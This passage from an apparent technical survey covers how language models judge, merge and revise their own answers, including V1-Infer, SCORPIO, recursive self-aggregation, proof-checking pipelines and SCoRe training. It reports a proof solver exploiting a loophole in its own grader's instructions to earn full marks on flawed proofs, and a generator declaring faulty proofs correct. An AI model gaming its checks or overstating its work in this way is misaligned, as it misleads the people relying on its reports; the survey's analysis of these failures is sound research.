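V1-Infer, which Singh and colleagues developed, judges candidates in pairs. (The same paper presents a training method, V1-PairRL.) For each pair, the model rates both candidates from 1 to 10. The higher rating wins, and the win counts for more if the difference is large. The weight of a comparison between candidates i and j is

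w = max( |rᵢ − rⱼ| / 9, τ ),

where r is a rating and τ is a small minimum that keeps near-ties from counting for nothing. A candidate's overall score is its weighted share of wins, with a tie worth half a win. For example, a candidate that beats one rival by 9 to 3 and loses to another by 6 to 7 has one win with a weight of 0.67 and one loss with a weight of 0.11. Its score is 0.67/0.78, or about 0.86, whereas an unweighted count would give 0.5.

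The procedure has two phases:

1. It pairs the candidates at random so that each one enters the tournament. It then finds candidates with too few comparisons and pairs them with rivals whose current scores are similar, until every candidate has reached a minimum number.
2. It ranks the candidates by score and compares close neighbours that haven't yet met, updating the ranking after each round. Chess tournaments use a similar scheme, called the Swiss system. The idea is to spend comparisons where the order is most uncertain.

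Singh and colleagues allowed 16, 32 or 48 comparisons among 16 candidates. They used the same 1-to-10 scale for the pointwise baseline, so the scale can't explain the difference between the methods. On CodeContests, a set of 165 competition programming problems, the open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 66.1% with pointwise judging and 73.3% with V1-Infer. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 39.4% to 46.1%. The largest gain, for GPT-OSS-20B on HMMT 2025, was 10 points, or only 3 of 30 problems.

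In these comparisons, both methods judge the same 16 candidates, but V1-Infer can make up to three times as many judging calls. When each method was limited to 64 calls, including those that generated the answers, Qwen3-4B averaged about 33% on the programming sets with pointwise judging and 45% with V1-Infer. An equal number of calls still slightly favours V1-Infer, because each of its judging prompts contains two solutions.

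Selection helped most on problems that the model often got wrong but sometimes got right. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, a single attempt by GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 40.2% of the time, while the candidate V1-Infer chose succeeded 63.9% of the time. On easy problems, single attempts already succeeded 99.3% of the time.

Pairwise judging also helped on real software. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 reported bugs in Python projects, then judged them from the bug report and the proposed changes alone, without running any code. The first patch fixed the bug in 26.3% of cases, the patch chosen by pointwise judging in 28.3%, and the patch chosen by V1-Infer in 33.3%. V1-Infer's choices fixed 21 more bugs than the first patches did.

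### SCORPIO: random groups, scored repeatedly

SCORPIO (Scoring Candidates Over Random Partitions) does away with the tournament. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Shuffle the N candidates and divide them into groups of K, usually four.
2. Show the model one group at a time and have it score every candidate in the group.
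3. Repeat the first two steps for M rounds, with a new shuffle each time.
4. Average each candidate's M scores and return the candidate with the highest average.

This takes MN/K judging calls. Ten rounds with 128 candidates in groups of four take 320 calls, while ten rounds of pointwise judging take 1,280.

Buvanesh and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B each write 128 answers per problem and judge them. They measured cost in dollars, counting all the text that the models read and wrote. On HMMT 2025 and a set of 100 puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than that of V1-Infer or pointwise judging, whichever did better. It also matched the better method's best accuracy at 17% to 41% lower cost. On LiveCodeBench, all three methods reached about the same peak accuracy, but SCORPIO reached it at 18% lower cost with GPT-OSS-20B.

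One HMMT problem illustrates how a group of answers can help. It asks for the smallest possible value of xyz, where x, y and z are positive numbers that satisfy three equations. The correct answer is 1/576, but a solver who assumes that all three numbers are greater than 1 gets 576. Of GPT-OSS-20B's 128 attempts, 45 were correct and 67 gave 576, so a majority vote would also pick the wrong answer.

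The researchers had the model score one of the wrong solutions 20 times on its own and 20 times in random groups of four. On its own, the solution got 10 out of 10 in 19 trials. In groups, it got a 1 or a 2 in 17 trials. In the one group they describe in detail, a solution with the answer 1/576 led the model to consider whether the numbers could be smaller than 1, and it then found the bad assumption.

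A group can provide this kind of help only if it contains a different answer. When 45 of the 128 solutions are correct, a wrong solution has about a 73% chance of being in a group of four with at least one correct solution. If only one solution were correct, the chance would be about 2% in each round. Groupwise judging may therefore help least when correct answers are rare, even though finding one would be most valuable then.

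Larger groups didn't always help. On LiveCodeBench, groups of eight made the model's errors more consistent, possibly because eight programs are hard to compare in a single prompt.

The two papers report conflicting results on how to choose which pairs of answers to compare. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B scored 76.3% on LiveCodeBench with their tournament and 72.5% with random pairs. Buvanesh and colleagues found that random pairs gave more stable rankings for the same amount of compute, although the tournament sometimes made fewer consistent errors on code. Singh and colleagues' gap amounts to only five of 131 problems, and the experiments used different numbers of candidates and different scoring rules, so neither result settles which method is better in general.

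SCORPIO can also judge unfinished answers. The model writes up to 2,048 tokens of each solution, scores the partial solutions in groups, drops the worst quarter and continues with the rest. It repeats this up to four times, which reduces 128 solutions to 41 if none finish early. With GPT-OSS-20B, this beat the best alternative by 10 points on LiveCodeBench. On AIME 2024, it only matched DeepConf, a method that uses less compute and drops solutions whose tokens have low probabilities.

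### Comparing one aspect at a time

Guan and Du divide each comparison into narrower questions. Their method uses a knockout tournament, so eight candidates need seven matches. In each match, five copies of one model judge the two solutions, with different prompts that cover aspects such as logical soundness, factual accuracy or mistakes in general. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and if its verdict depends on the order, its vote goes to one of the two at random. The candidate with more votes advances.

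In one match, two solutions counted the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle under certain conditions. The first gave 8 because it treated rotations as the same arrangement, although the problem counted them as different. The second gave 56. Four judges preferred the second solution, and the fifth, whose job was to check units, had no preference.

Most of their experiments used a smaller model to judge a larger one's answers, but in a separate test, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each judged their own. The table compares a majority vote over eight answers with two ways of using the five judges. One is the tournament. In the other, each judge approves or rejects every answer separately, and the answer with the most approvals wins. In the chess task, the model must complete the last move of a game with a legal square.

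| Model | Method | AIME (150) | HMMT (93) | HLE (300) | Chess (300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Majority vote | 88.0 | 37.6 | 8.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Separate approval | 84.7 | 32.3 | 10.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Tournament | 90.0 | 38.7 | 13.3 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | Majority vote | 53.3 | 25.8 | 10.0 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | Separate approval | 57.3 | 29.0 | 10.7 | 49.0 |
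| GPT-5 mini | Tournament | 64.7 | 35.5 | 11.3 | 53.3 |

The tournament scored highest in every column. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved three more problems on AIME and one more on HMMT than with a majority vote, differences that could easily be chance. The gains on chess were much larger, at about 10 points for both models. A chess position often has several legal answers, so correct votes can split among them.

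However, the tournament takes more compute than a majority vote, because after generating the same eight answers it also needs 70 comparisons (seven matches, each with five judges and two orders).

### Majority vote at equal cost

A majority vote can work even when most of a model's answers are wrong. If 30% of its answers to a problem are correct and no single wrong answer reaches 20%, the correct answer will win a large enough vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an early result where voting over 40 answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The vote fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one, as in the problem about xyz, and taking more samples then only makes the wrong answer more certain to win.

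Comparisons between voting and judging often ignore the cost of the judging. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, count it explicitly. If a model writes S solutions and checks each one V times, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the total cost in units of one solution is

C = S(1 + λV).

If each check is as long as a solution, writing 8 solutions and checking each one 32 times takes as much compute as a majority vote over 264 solutions.

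In their experiments, one model wrote the solutions and judged each one separately, and the procedure returned the one with the highest average score. The table includes only models that judged their own answers without special training. The researchers also trained smaller models as verifiers, but those learned from GPT-4o, which had seen the correct solutions.

| Model and benchmark | Cost for judging to match the vote's best result | Cost for judging to beat it | Improvement |
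|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GPQA | – | 256 times | 2.5% |

Voting was better at low budgets in every case. Judging did better only after voting had stopped improving, at about 128 solutions in one experiment. The gains were also tiny, about two questions each at most, because Singhi and colleagues used 128 MATH problems and 64 GPQA questions.

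These results concern pointwise judging, the weakest of the three formats, so pairwise or groupwise judging might do better. But the main comparisons for V1-Infer and SCORPIO leave out majority voting, even on HMMT, where it would have needed only the answers already generated. Their gains on mathematics therefore show that they improve on other judging methods, but not that they beat majority voting.

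Majority voting usually doesn't work for programs, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. The same is true of patches, essays and plans. For these tasks, the alternatives to self-discrimination are taking the first answer or running tests, and V1-Infer's gains on code are its most useful results.

### Errors that repetition can't remove

Repeating a judgment and averaging the scores reduces errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but not errors the model makes every time. Buvanesh and colleagues separate these two kinds of error with a short derivation.

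Take one correct and one incorrect candidate, and let p be the probability that the judging procedure scores the incorrect one at least as high. Let Z be 1 if this happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average of Z is then p. Because Z can only be 0 or 1, Z² equals Z, so the average of Z² is also p. Variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average, which here is p − p², or p(1 − p). Rearranging gives

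p = p² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the squared bias, because a perfect judge would have an average of 0. The second is the variance, which measures how much the verdict changes between runs. Averaging both terms over all pairs of correct and incorrect candidates gives the two parts of the total ranking error.

Suppose a model's probability of misranking a pair is 0.2 for 90% of pairs and 0.8 for the other 10%. Its ranking error is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. The squared bias is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.10, and the variance is 0.16 for both kinds of pair. The next table shows the effect of having the model judge each pair several times independently and taking the majority verdict.

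| Judgments per pair | Ranking error | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Unlimited | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

With enough repetition, the model always ranks correctly the pairs it usually gets right, and always misranks the pairs it usually gets wrong. Repetition can therefore remove only 0.16 of the 0.26 error. The remaining 0.10 is the share of pairs that the model misranks more than half the time.

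Repetition removes the bias from the easier pairs and increases it for the harder ones. In this example the two changes happen to cancel out, so the final error equals the initial squared bias. If the model misranked the easier pairs with probability 0.3, the squared bias would start at 0.145 and the final error would still be 0.10. The squared bias of a single judgment is therefore not enough to predict the error that remains after many judgments.

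The measured errors follow the same pattern. When SCORPIO went from 10 rounds to 20, the variance fell by 19% to 28%, while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. By round 20, squared bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that this share would reach 91% to 99% with unlimited rounds.

A model's preference for its own text probably explains little of this bias, since all the candidates are its own. A more likely cause is that the same misconceptions affect both its solutions and its checks. For example, a model that assumes x, y and z are greater than 1 when it solves the problem may assume the same when it checks the solution.

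If repeating a question produces the same errors, asking different questions may help. Guan and Du had GPT-5 mini judge GPT-5.2's solutions to HMMT problems in a knockout tournament. Asking once per match which solution was better gave 28.0% accuracy. Asking five times and taking a vote raised this to 31.2%, while using five judges, each assessing a different aspect of the solutions, raised it to 39.8%.

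A different judge can help even more. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen's answers, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on HMMT and from 57.0% to 71.6% on LiveCodeBench. This is no longer self-improvement, but it shows that Qwen had generated many correct answers that it failed to pick.

### The gap to a perfect judge

Across the two models and three benchmarks, SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128. Generating more candidates tends to widen this kind of gap, because pass@N rises faster than the accuracy of the answers the model selects. With V1-Infer and GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench, the gap grew from about 5 points with 8 candidates to about 11 with 128.

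Some of the gap on mathematics may not be worth closing, because pass@128 also counts lucky guesses as correct. A careful judge might reject a lucky guess and score lower as a result. Lucky guesses are much less likely to explain the gap on programming problems, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

Stronger models could still gain from better selection. Buvanesh and colleagues report that on the fourth version of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer, pass@5 is 13.0 points higher than pass@1 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points higher for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Perfect selection among five attempts could add no more than that, and the researchers didn't test how much of it either model could gain by judging its own work. They did test Gemini 3.1 Pro on an earlier version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, with eight attempts per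 task. The model compared summaries of its attempts in groups of four, and its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below pass@8.

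## What do long loops of checking, merging and revising achieve on hard problems?

Choosing among finished answers can never do better than pass@N, and rewriting a single draft often returns the same text with the same error. Since 2025, researchers have combined choosing and rewriting in long loops where a model reads its own attempts, writes new ones, checks them and starts again. These loops use from a few dozen to tens of thousands of model calls on one problem.

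### Merging a pool of answers

In recursive self-aggregation (RSA), which Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, a model repeatedly merges its own solutions:

1. The model writes N independent solutions, which form the first pool.
2. For each of the N places in the next pool, the procedure draws K solutions at random from the current one.
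3. The model reads the problem and those K solutions and writes an improved one. The N new solutions replace the old pool.
4. After T rounds of steps 2 and 3, the procedure returns a random solution from the final pool.

In RSA, the model doesn't score anything, run code or use an answer key. The idea is that a solution with a wrong answer can still contain correct steps, which the model can reuse. With N and K both set to 1, RSA becomes ordinary self-refinement.

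The main experiments used Qwen3-4B with N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10, or about 160 solutions per problem. Majority voting used the same number, while self-refinement revised a single solution over ten rounds. SuperGPQA consists of graduate-level knowledge questions.

| Benchmark | One answer | Self-refinement | Majority vote | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 43.9 | 53.3 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 47.6 |
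| LiveCodeBench | 49.6 | 51.4 | – | 56.7 |
| Puzzle games | 53.9 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 69.0 |
| SuperGPQA | 41.9 | 43.5 | 48.2 | 47.4 |

Majority voting alone gives 24 of RSA's 29 points of improvement on AIME, but only 8 of 20 on HMMT. Merging therefore seems to help most where the correct answer is rarely the most common one. Averaged over four runs, RSA solves about 1.5 more problems than voting on AIME and about four more on HMMT. Both methods generate the same number of solutions, but RSA uses more compute because each merging prompt contains four earlier solutions.

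Reading two solutions instead of one gave most of the benefit, and reading more than three added little. Venkatraman and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Flash on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Its score rose from 37.8% to 59.3%, higher than the more powerful Gemini 3 Deep Think's, and it cost about a tenth as much.

### How a pool loses its correct answers

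Merging can also lose a correct answer that appears in only a few solutions. Suppose one of N solutions is correct, and the model merges N groups of K solutions each. The correct solution then appears in K groups on average. If the model reproduces it with probability q from a group that contains it, and never from any other group, the next pool will have Kq correct solutions on average. The correct answer therefore tends to become more common if q is above 1/K (25% when K is 4) and to disappear if q is lower.

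The correct answer can also disappear by chance. With N = 16 and q at exactly 25%, each new solution has a 1 in 16 chance of being correct. The chance that all 16 are wrong, and the correct answer vanishes in the first round, is (15/16)^16, or about 36%.

Venkatraman and colleagues found that pass@N stayed fairly stable across rounds on the mathematics contests but fell by 6% to 8% on LiveCodeBench. In 2026, Singh and colleagues found that pass@N fell steadily on LiveCodeBench for both GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, because RSA often discarded or spoiled correct solutions that differed from the rest. The average accuracy of solutions in the pool still rose, but it rarely exceeded the first pool's pass@N, so a good enough judge could have done as well by choosing from the original solutions. Singh and colleagues' own pairwise tournament, V1-Infer, beat RSA on LiveCodeBench with fewer model calls.

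A larger pool of solutions should preserve rare correct answers, but it can also preserve rare flawed approaches. When Buvanesh and colleagues increased the pool from 8 solutions to 128 with GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench, final accuracy fell by 6 points while computation rose about 16-fold.

One programming problem shows how this can happen. The model had to return a complete program, but in 5.8% of its first responses it tried to call a testing tool that wasn't available. A pool of 8 responses has about a 62% chance of containing none with this error, while a pool of 128 would contain about seven on average. After ten rounds, 40% of the large pool had the error. When the researchers had the model score the pool with SCORPIO after each round and keep only the better half, the error almost disappeared, and accuracy on this problem rose from 40% to 87%. With this pruning, larger pools improved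 accuracy on the benchmark as a whole.

### Keeping notes between attempts

RSA passes on whole solutions but keeps no record of what went wrong. Zhuang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Recursive Thinking*, had the model keep a list of lessons instead. Each round of their method, TRT, has three stages:

1. The model plans a different strategy for each attempt, such as a greedy algorithm or dynamic programming, and writes the attempts with its notes in the prompt.
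2. It picks the best solution so far.
3. It compares the round's other attempts with that solution and adds notes on what to avoid.

The notes are mostly warnings, because recording failures raised AIME accuracy more than recording successes did. Even after 64 rounds, the notes took up less than 1.5% of the model's context.

With TRT, two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, reached 100% on AIME 2024 and 2025. Each model made one attempt per round for 64 rounds, and a majority vote over the rounds decided the final answer. On AIME 2025, a plain majority vote over 64 independent attempts scored 96.7% for GPT-OSS and 93.3% for Qwen, so TRT solved one more problem with GPT-OSS and two more with Qwen. Each model also missed a problem in one of three runs, so GPT-OSS only matched the plain vote in that run.

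The programming results are more informative. Zhuang and colleagues tested two OpenAI reasoning models on 203 hard LiveCodeBench problems, using two programs per round for eight rounds. The models also wrote tests, which the system ran on the candidate programs to help choose the best one.

| Method | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 63.5 | 57.1 |
| TRT without running tests | 66.5 | 61.6 |
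| TRT with tests | 73.9 | 71.9 |
| RSA with a pool of two | 70.4 | 69.7 |

TRT's full gains are 10.4 and 14.8 points, and running the tests accounts for about 70% of each. Running a program gives the model information it didn't have, as in Reflexion, although the paper describes this as improvement without external feedback because the model writes the tests itself. Without running the tests, TRT did 4 to 8 points worse than RSA, which by design runs no code and here had a much smaller pool than usual.

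By the last round, o4-mini had solved 28% of the problems after failing them at first, but it now failed another 15% that it had originally solved. That is about a quarter of its initial successes, although some of the loss may be ordinary variation between attempts. TRT also solved 36 problems that ten independent attempts had failed to solve. It wrote up to 16 programs for each, so more sampling alone might have solved a few of them.

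In one of the 36, the task was to turn one string of zeros and ones into another at the lowest cost, where a flip costs more when the string contains more ones. In the first four rounds, the model's programs passed most of its own tests but were wrong because they never flipped positions that were 1 in both strings. Its notes eventually included the idea of temporarily setting such positions to 0, and the model wrote a correct program in the fifth round.

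### Repairing each answer before the vote

A simpler loop keeps the attempts separate until the end. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had a model write eight solutions and repair each one over four rounds, then took a majority vote. In each round, the model continued or rewrote the solution, criticised it, and corrected it using that criticism. The loop used no outside verifier or code execution.

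The researchers also tested a version without the criticism. In the table, AMC is a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, and each is worth 2.5 points.

| Model and benchmark | Vote over 8 | Repair without criticism | Repair with criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 79.0 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 29.4 | 55.6 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.5 |
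| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AMC | 17.5 | 27.5 | 32.5 |

The small model's score on MATH-500 nearly doubled, rising by 28.6 points, but only 2.4 of those points came from the criticism. The rest came from having the model continue and rewrite its work. A jump this large suggests that many first attempts were unfinished or badly formatted, although the experiment doesn't test that.

The comparison with voting is also uneven because repair uses far more computation. Writing eight solutions and repairing them over four rounds takes 104 model calls (8 to write and 96 to repair), while voting takes only 8. Bilal and colleagues measured the extra computation, but their main comparison equalises only the number of starting solutions. More rounds didn't reliably raise scores. With eight samples on AMC, the small model scored 25.0%, 27.5%, 32.5% and 27.5% after two, three, four and five rounds.

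### Proofs, where there is nothing to vote on

A contest such as AIME requires only a number for each answer, so a model can succeed by guessing or recognising a familiar problem. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, note that 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems closely resembled problems already online. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six new problems a year and requires a full proof for each. Majority voting doesn't work for proofs, just as it doesn't for programs, so the loop depends on the model's ability to check an argument.

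Their pipeline uses one model in every role:

1. The model writes a solution, with instructions to be rigorous and to report partial results instead of guessing.
2. It reviews and improves its work.
3. Under a verifier prompt, it checks each step and lists critical errors and gaps in the justification, without trying to fix them.
4. Optionally, it reviews this list and removes mistaken complaints.
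5. It revises the solution and returns to step 3.
6. The procedure accepts a solution that passes five separate checks and rejects one whose serious faults persist.

Some of the benefit may come simply from using more reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 in a call, and it nearly always used them all on the first draft. Step 2 gives it up to 32,768 more before any formal checking begins.

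The pipeline solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, without web search or code. All three models failed on the sixth problem. Huang and Yang published the proofs. Gemini's first solutions to two of the problems used hints, such as a suggestion to try induction, but it later solved both without hints, using more computation.

MathArena, the contest-testing site, had earlier given the same models 32 attempts at each problem and let each model choose its best. Human graders scored the chosen answers at 31.6% for Gemini, 21.4% for Grok-4 and 38.1% for GPT-5. Self-discrimination alone was not enough, but the pipeline also used far more computation. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the pipeline as taking around 20 rounds per run and up to 100 runs per problem, which can add up to thousands of calls.

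The best evidence for the pipeline comes from an independent test. MathArena ran the public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 contest for university students, held after the code's release. The pipeline scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone. Those scores would have ranked third and 92nd among the 434 human entrants.

### When the checker accepts a wrong proof

The pipeline did much worse on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 30 difficult olympiad-style problems. For 28 of them, it produced a proof that its own grader gave full marks five times in a row, but human experts gave its proofs an average score of 24%. Dang and colleagues found that the solver had been exploiting a loophole in the grader's instructions.

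Long revision loops can fall into a "cognitive well", where the model removes the faults its grader can see until the proof looks sound but still contains a fatal error, which the grader treats as a minor slip. They can also reach a "plateau", where the grader keeps finding real gaps that the solver can't fix. The grader's scores are a poor guide to progress there, because a grader that can't solve the problem can't identify which gaps are fixable.

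A long loop can still work with a weak checker if it repairs errors more often than it introduces them. With a recovery rate of r and a harm rate of h in each round, the probability of being right moves towards

r / (r + h).

With r = 5% and h = 2.5%, the limit is 67%, and a model that starts at 10% would reach about 61% after 30 rounds. In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that long loops can extend what smaller open models solve, even though these models are weak at verifying and refining answers. The formula assumes that both rates stay constant, but in a cognitive well r falls towards zero because the grader no longer flags errors.

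Dang and colleagues test doubtful claims separately from the proof. Their procedure writes four solutions and accepts one if it gets full marks in three separate gradings. If none does, the model identifies statements that the proofs depend on, and fresh copies try to prove each statement and its opposite without seeing the original argument. If a copy proves the opposite, the solver receives feedback that its approach is wrong. One solver in each new round starts from scratch so that the solvers don't all follow the same idea.

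With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this procedure scored 87.6% on the advanced problems at about $9 per problem. An automatic grader with reference solutions assigned that score, but experts who graded separate runs with two earlier Gemini models largely agreed with the grader. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model used to test the older Huang and Yang pipeline, the procedure more than doubled that pipeline's expert-graded score at less than a tenth of the cost.

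Dang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to their grading and to testing claims separately. Their solver prompt alone scored 5.10 out of 7 on an easier set of problems, compared with 4.92 for Huang and Yang's, so better first drafts explain little of the gain.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, instead trained its model to check proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that an untrained generator tended to declare its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found faults in them.

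They first had mathematicians score proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and trained a verifier to write a criticism and predict the score. But the verifier could predict the right score while inventing faults, so they trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. Adding its judgments to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's scores less accurate. However, the meta-verifier also produced those quality ratings, so they are not independent evidence.

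The generator then learned to write a proof and an honest assessment of it. Leaving aside a check on the format, its reward was

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its criticism).

The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct proof with a sound self-assessment. For a fundamentally flawed proof, it receives 0 if it rates the proof as perfect, but 0.24 if it gives the proof a 0 and explains the faults well. Human mathematicians supplied the original labels, but in the last two rounds of training an automatic process labelled new proofs instead, by collecting many criticisms of each proof and using the meta-verifier to confirm them.

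For the hardest problems, the finished model both writes and checks the proofs. It starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, which takes 4,096 checks. It then pairs the 64 best proofs with criticisms and writes revisions, repeating this until a proof passes all 64 checks or for up to 16 rounds. Dang and colleagues estimate that this can take about 64,000 calls and cost $3,000 per problem.

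Human experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of six problems at IMO 2025 and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. The China and Putnam problems had been public for about a year, so their solutions may have been in the training data.

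Shao and colleagues report that when the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof. This is much better than the graders that accepted wrong proofs on ProofBench. In a separate test on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 IMO, proof quality rose as the model revised its work up to seven times, and the proofs it rated highest were better than average. The team's own verifier graded these proofs, so the contest results are stronger evidence. But those results came from combining specialised training with an enormous search, so they don't show how much each helped.

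Cost alone explains little of the difference in advanced ProofBench scores. The systems use different models, so the table is not a controlled comparison of methods.

| System | Score | Estimated cost per problem | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yang, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | Over $300 | Human experts |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 61.9% | $3,000 | DeepSeek's experts |
| Dang and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.6% | About $9 | Automatic grader with reference solutions |

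### From contests to research

Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that Feng and colleagues described in 2026, applies the same kind of loop to research problems. A version of Gemini Deep Think generates, verifies and revises solutions. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a researcher states a problem in ordinary language, and the system repeats the cycle until it reaches a conclusion it judges reliable.

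*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved four problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection without human help, and worked with human collaborators to solve a generalised version of a fifth. It also solved six of the ten problems in FirstProof, a set of research questions that mathematicians had answered but not yet published. Its answers could therefore be compared with human proofs that it couldn't have copied from its training data.

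Aletheia also came first in the expert-graded ProofBench comparison by Dang and colleagues, who note that Google hasn't disclosed the system's cost or computation. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the checking and revising contributed without those figures and the score of the same Gemini model working alone for as long.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Buvanesh and colleagues credit this to models' ability to explore, check and revise their work, but they don't estimate how much self-checking contributed. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found that almost every new refinement system bases its criticism on an outside signal, such as the results of running code or searching for information, rather than on the model's judgment alone.

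## Can a model be trained to find and fix its own errors?

Prompting a model to review its reasoning often lowers its accuracy when no answer key guides the revision, so several groups have tried training models to find and fix their own errors. Using an answer key during training is legitimate because the trained model can then revise its answers without one.

### Why copying good corrections fails

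The obvious method is to collect successful corrections and fine-tune the model on them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They had the model solve each problem, then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error and rewrite the solution, without revealing whether the first answer was right.

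Researchers built the training examples in two ways. A version of STaR kept only the cases where the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Pair-SFT paired a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem, as if the second had corrected the first. Both methods used the answer key to tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone.

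| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

All the figures are percentages of the 500 test problems. Without training, the model changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones, perhaps because the instruction, like RCI's, implied there was an error. Pair-SFT did best, but its gain of 1.8 points is only nine problems. The gain came from leaving more right answers alone, since the model corrected hardly any more wrong ones. With right-to-right examples added, Pair-SFT didn't correct any wrong answers or make any right ones wrong.

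Kumar and colleagues found two causes. The first is distribution shift, a mismatch between the examples used to train a model and the ones it later has to handle. The training examples contain the original model's mistakes, but training changes the model and therefore its mistakes. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting the original model's answers and worse at correcting its own new ones.

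The second cause, which they call behaviour collapse, is that the model learns to write the best first answer it can and then repeat it with few or no changes. Reinforcement learning fixes the distribution shift, because the model writes fresh attempts throughout training and so always trains on its current mistakes, but it doesn't fix the collapse. On the training problems, a model can get the full reward either by correcting its first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. Only learning to correct answers helps with new problems, and ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't favour it.

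### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe, the method that Kumar and colleagues developed, tries to make correction the more rewarding habit. Its first stage trains the second answer while holding the first in place. For a problem x, a first answer y₁ and a second answer y₂, it maximises the average of

r(y₂) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) ),

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for first answers (π) have moved from the original model's (π₀). A large β makes any change to the first answer expensive, so the model can earn more only by improving the second.

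The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress between them:

α · [ r(y₂) − r(y₁) ].

Kumar and colleagues recommend setting α above 1. The table shows the total reward for each outcome with α = 2, leaving out a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

| First answer | Second answer | Reward without bonus | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
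| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |

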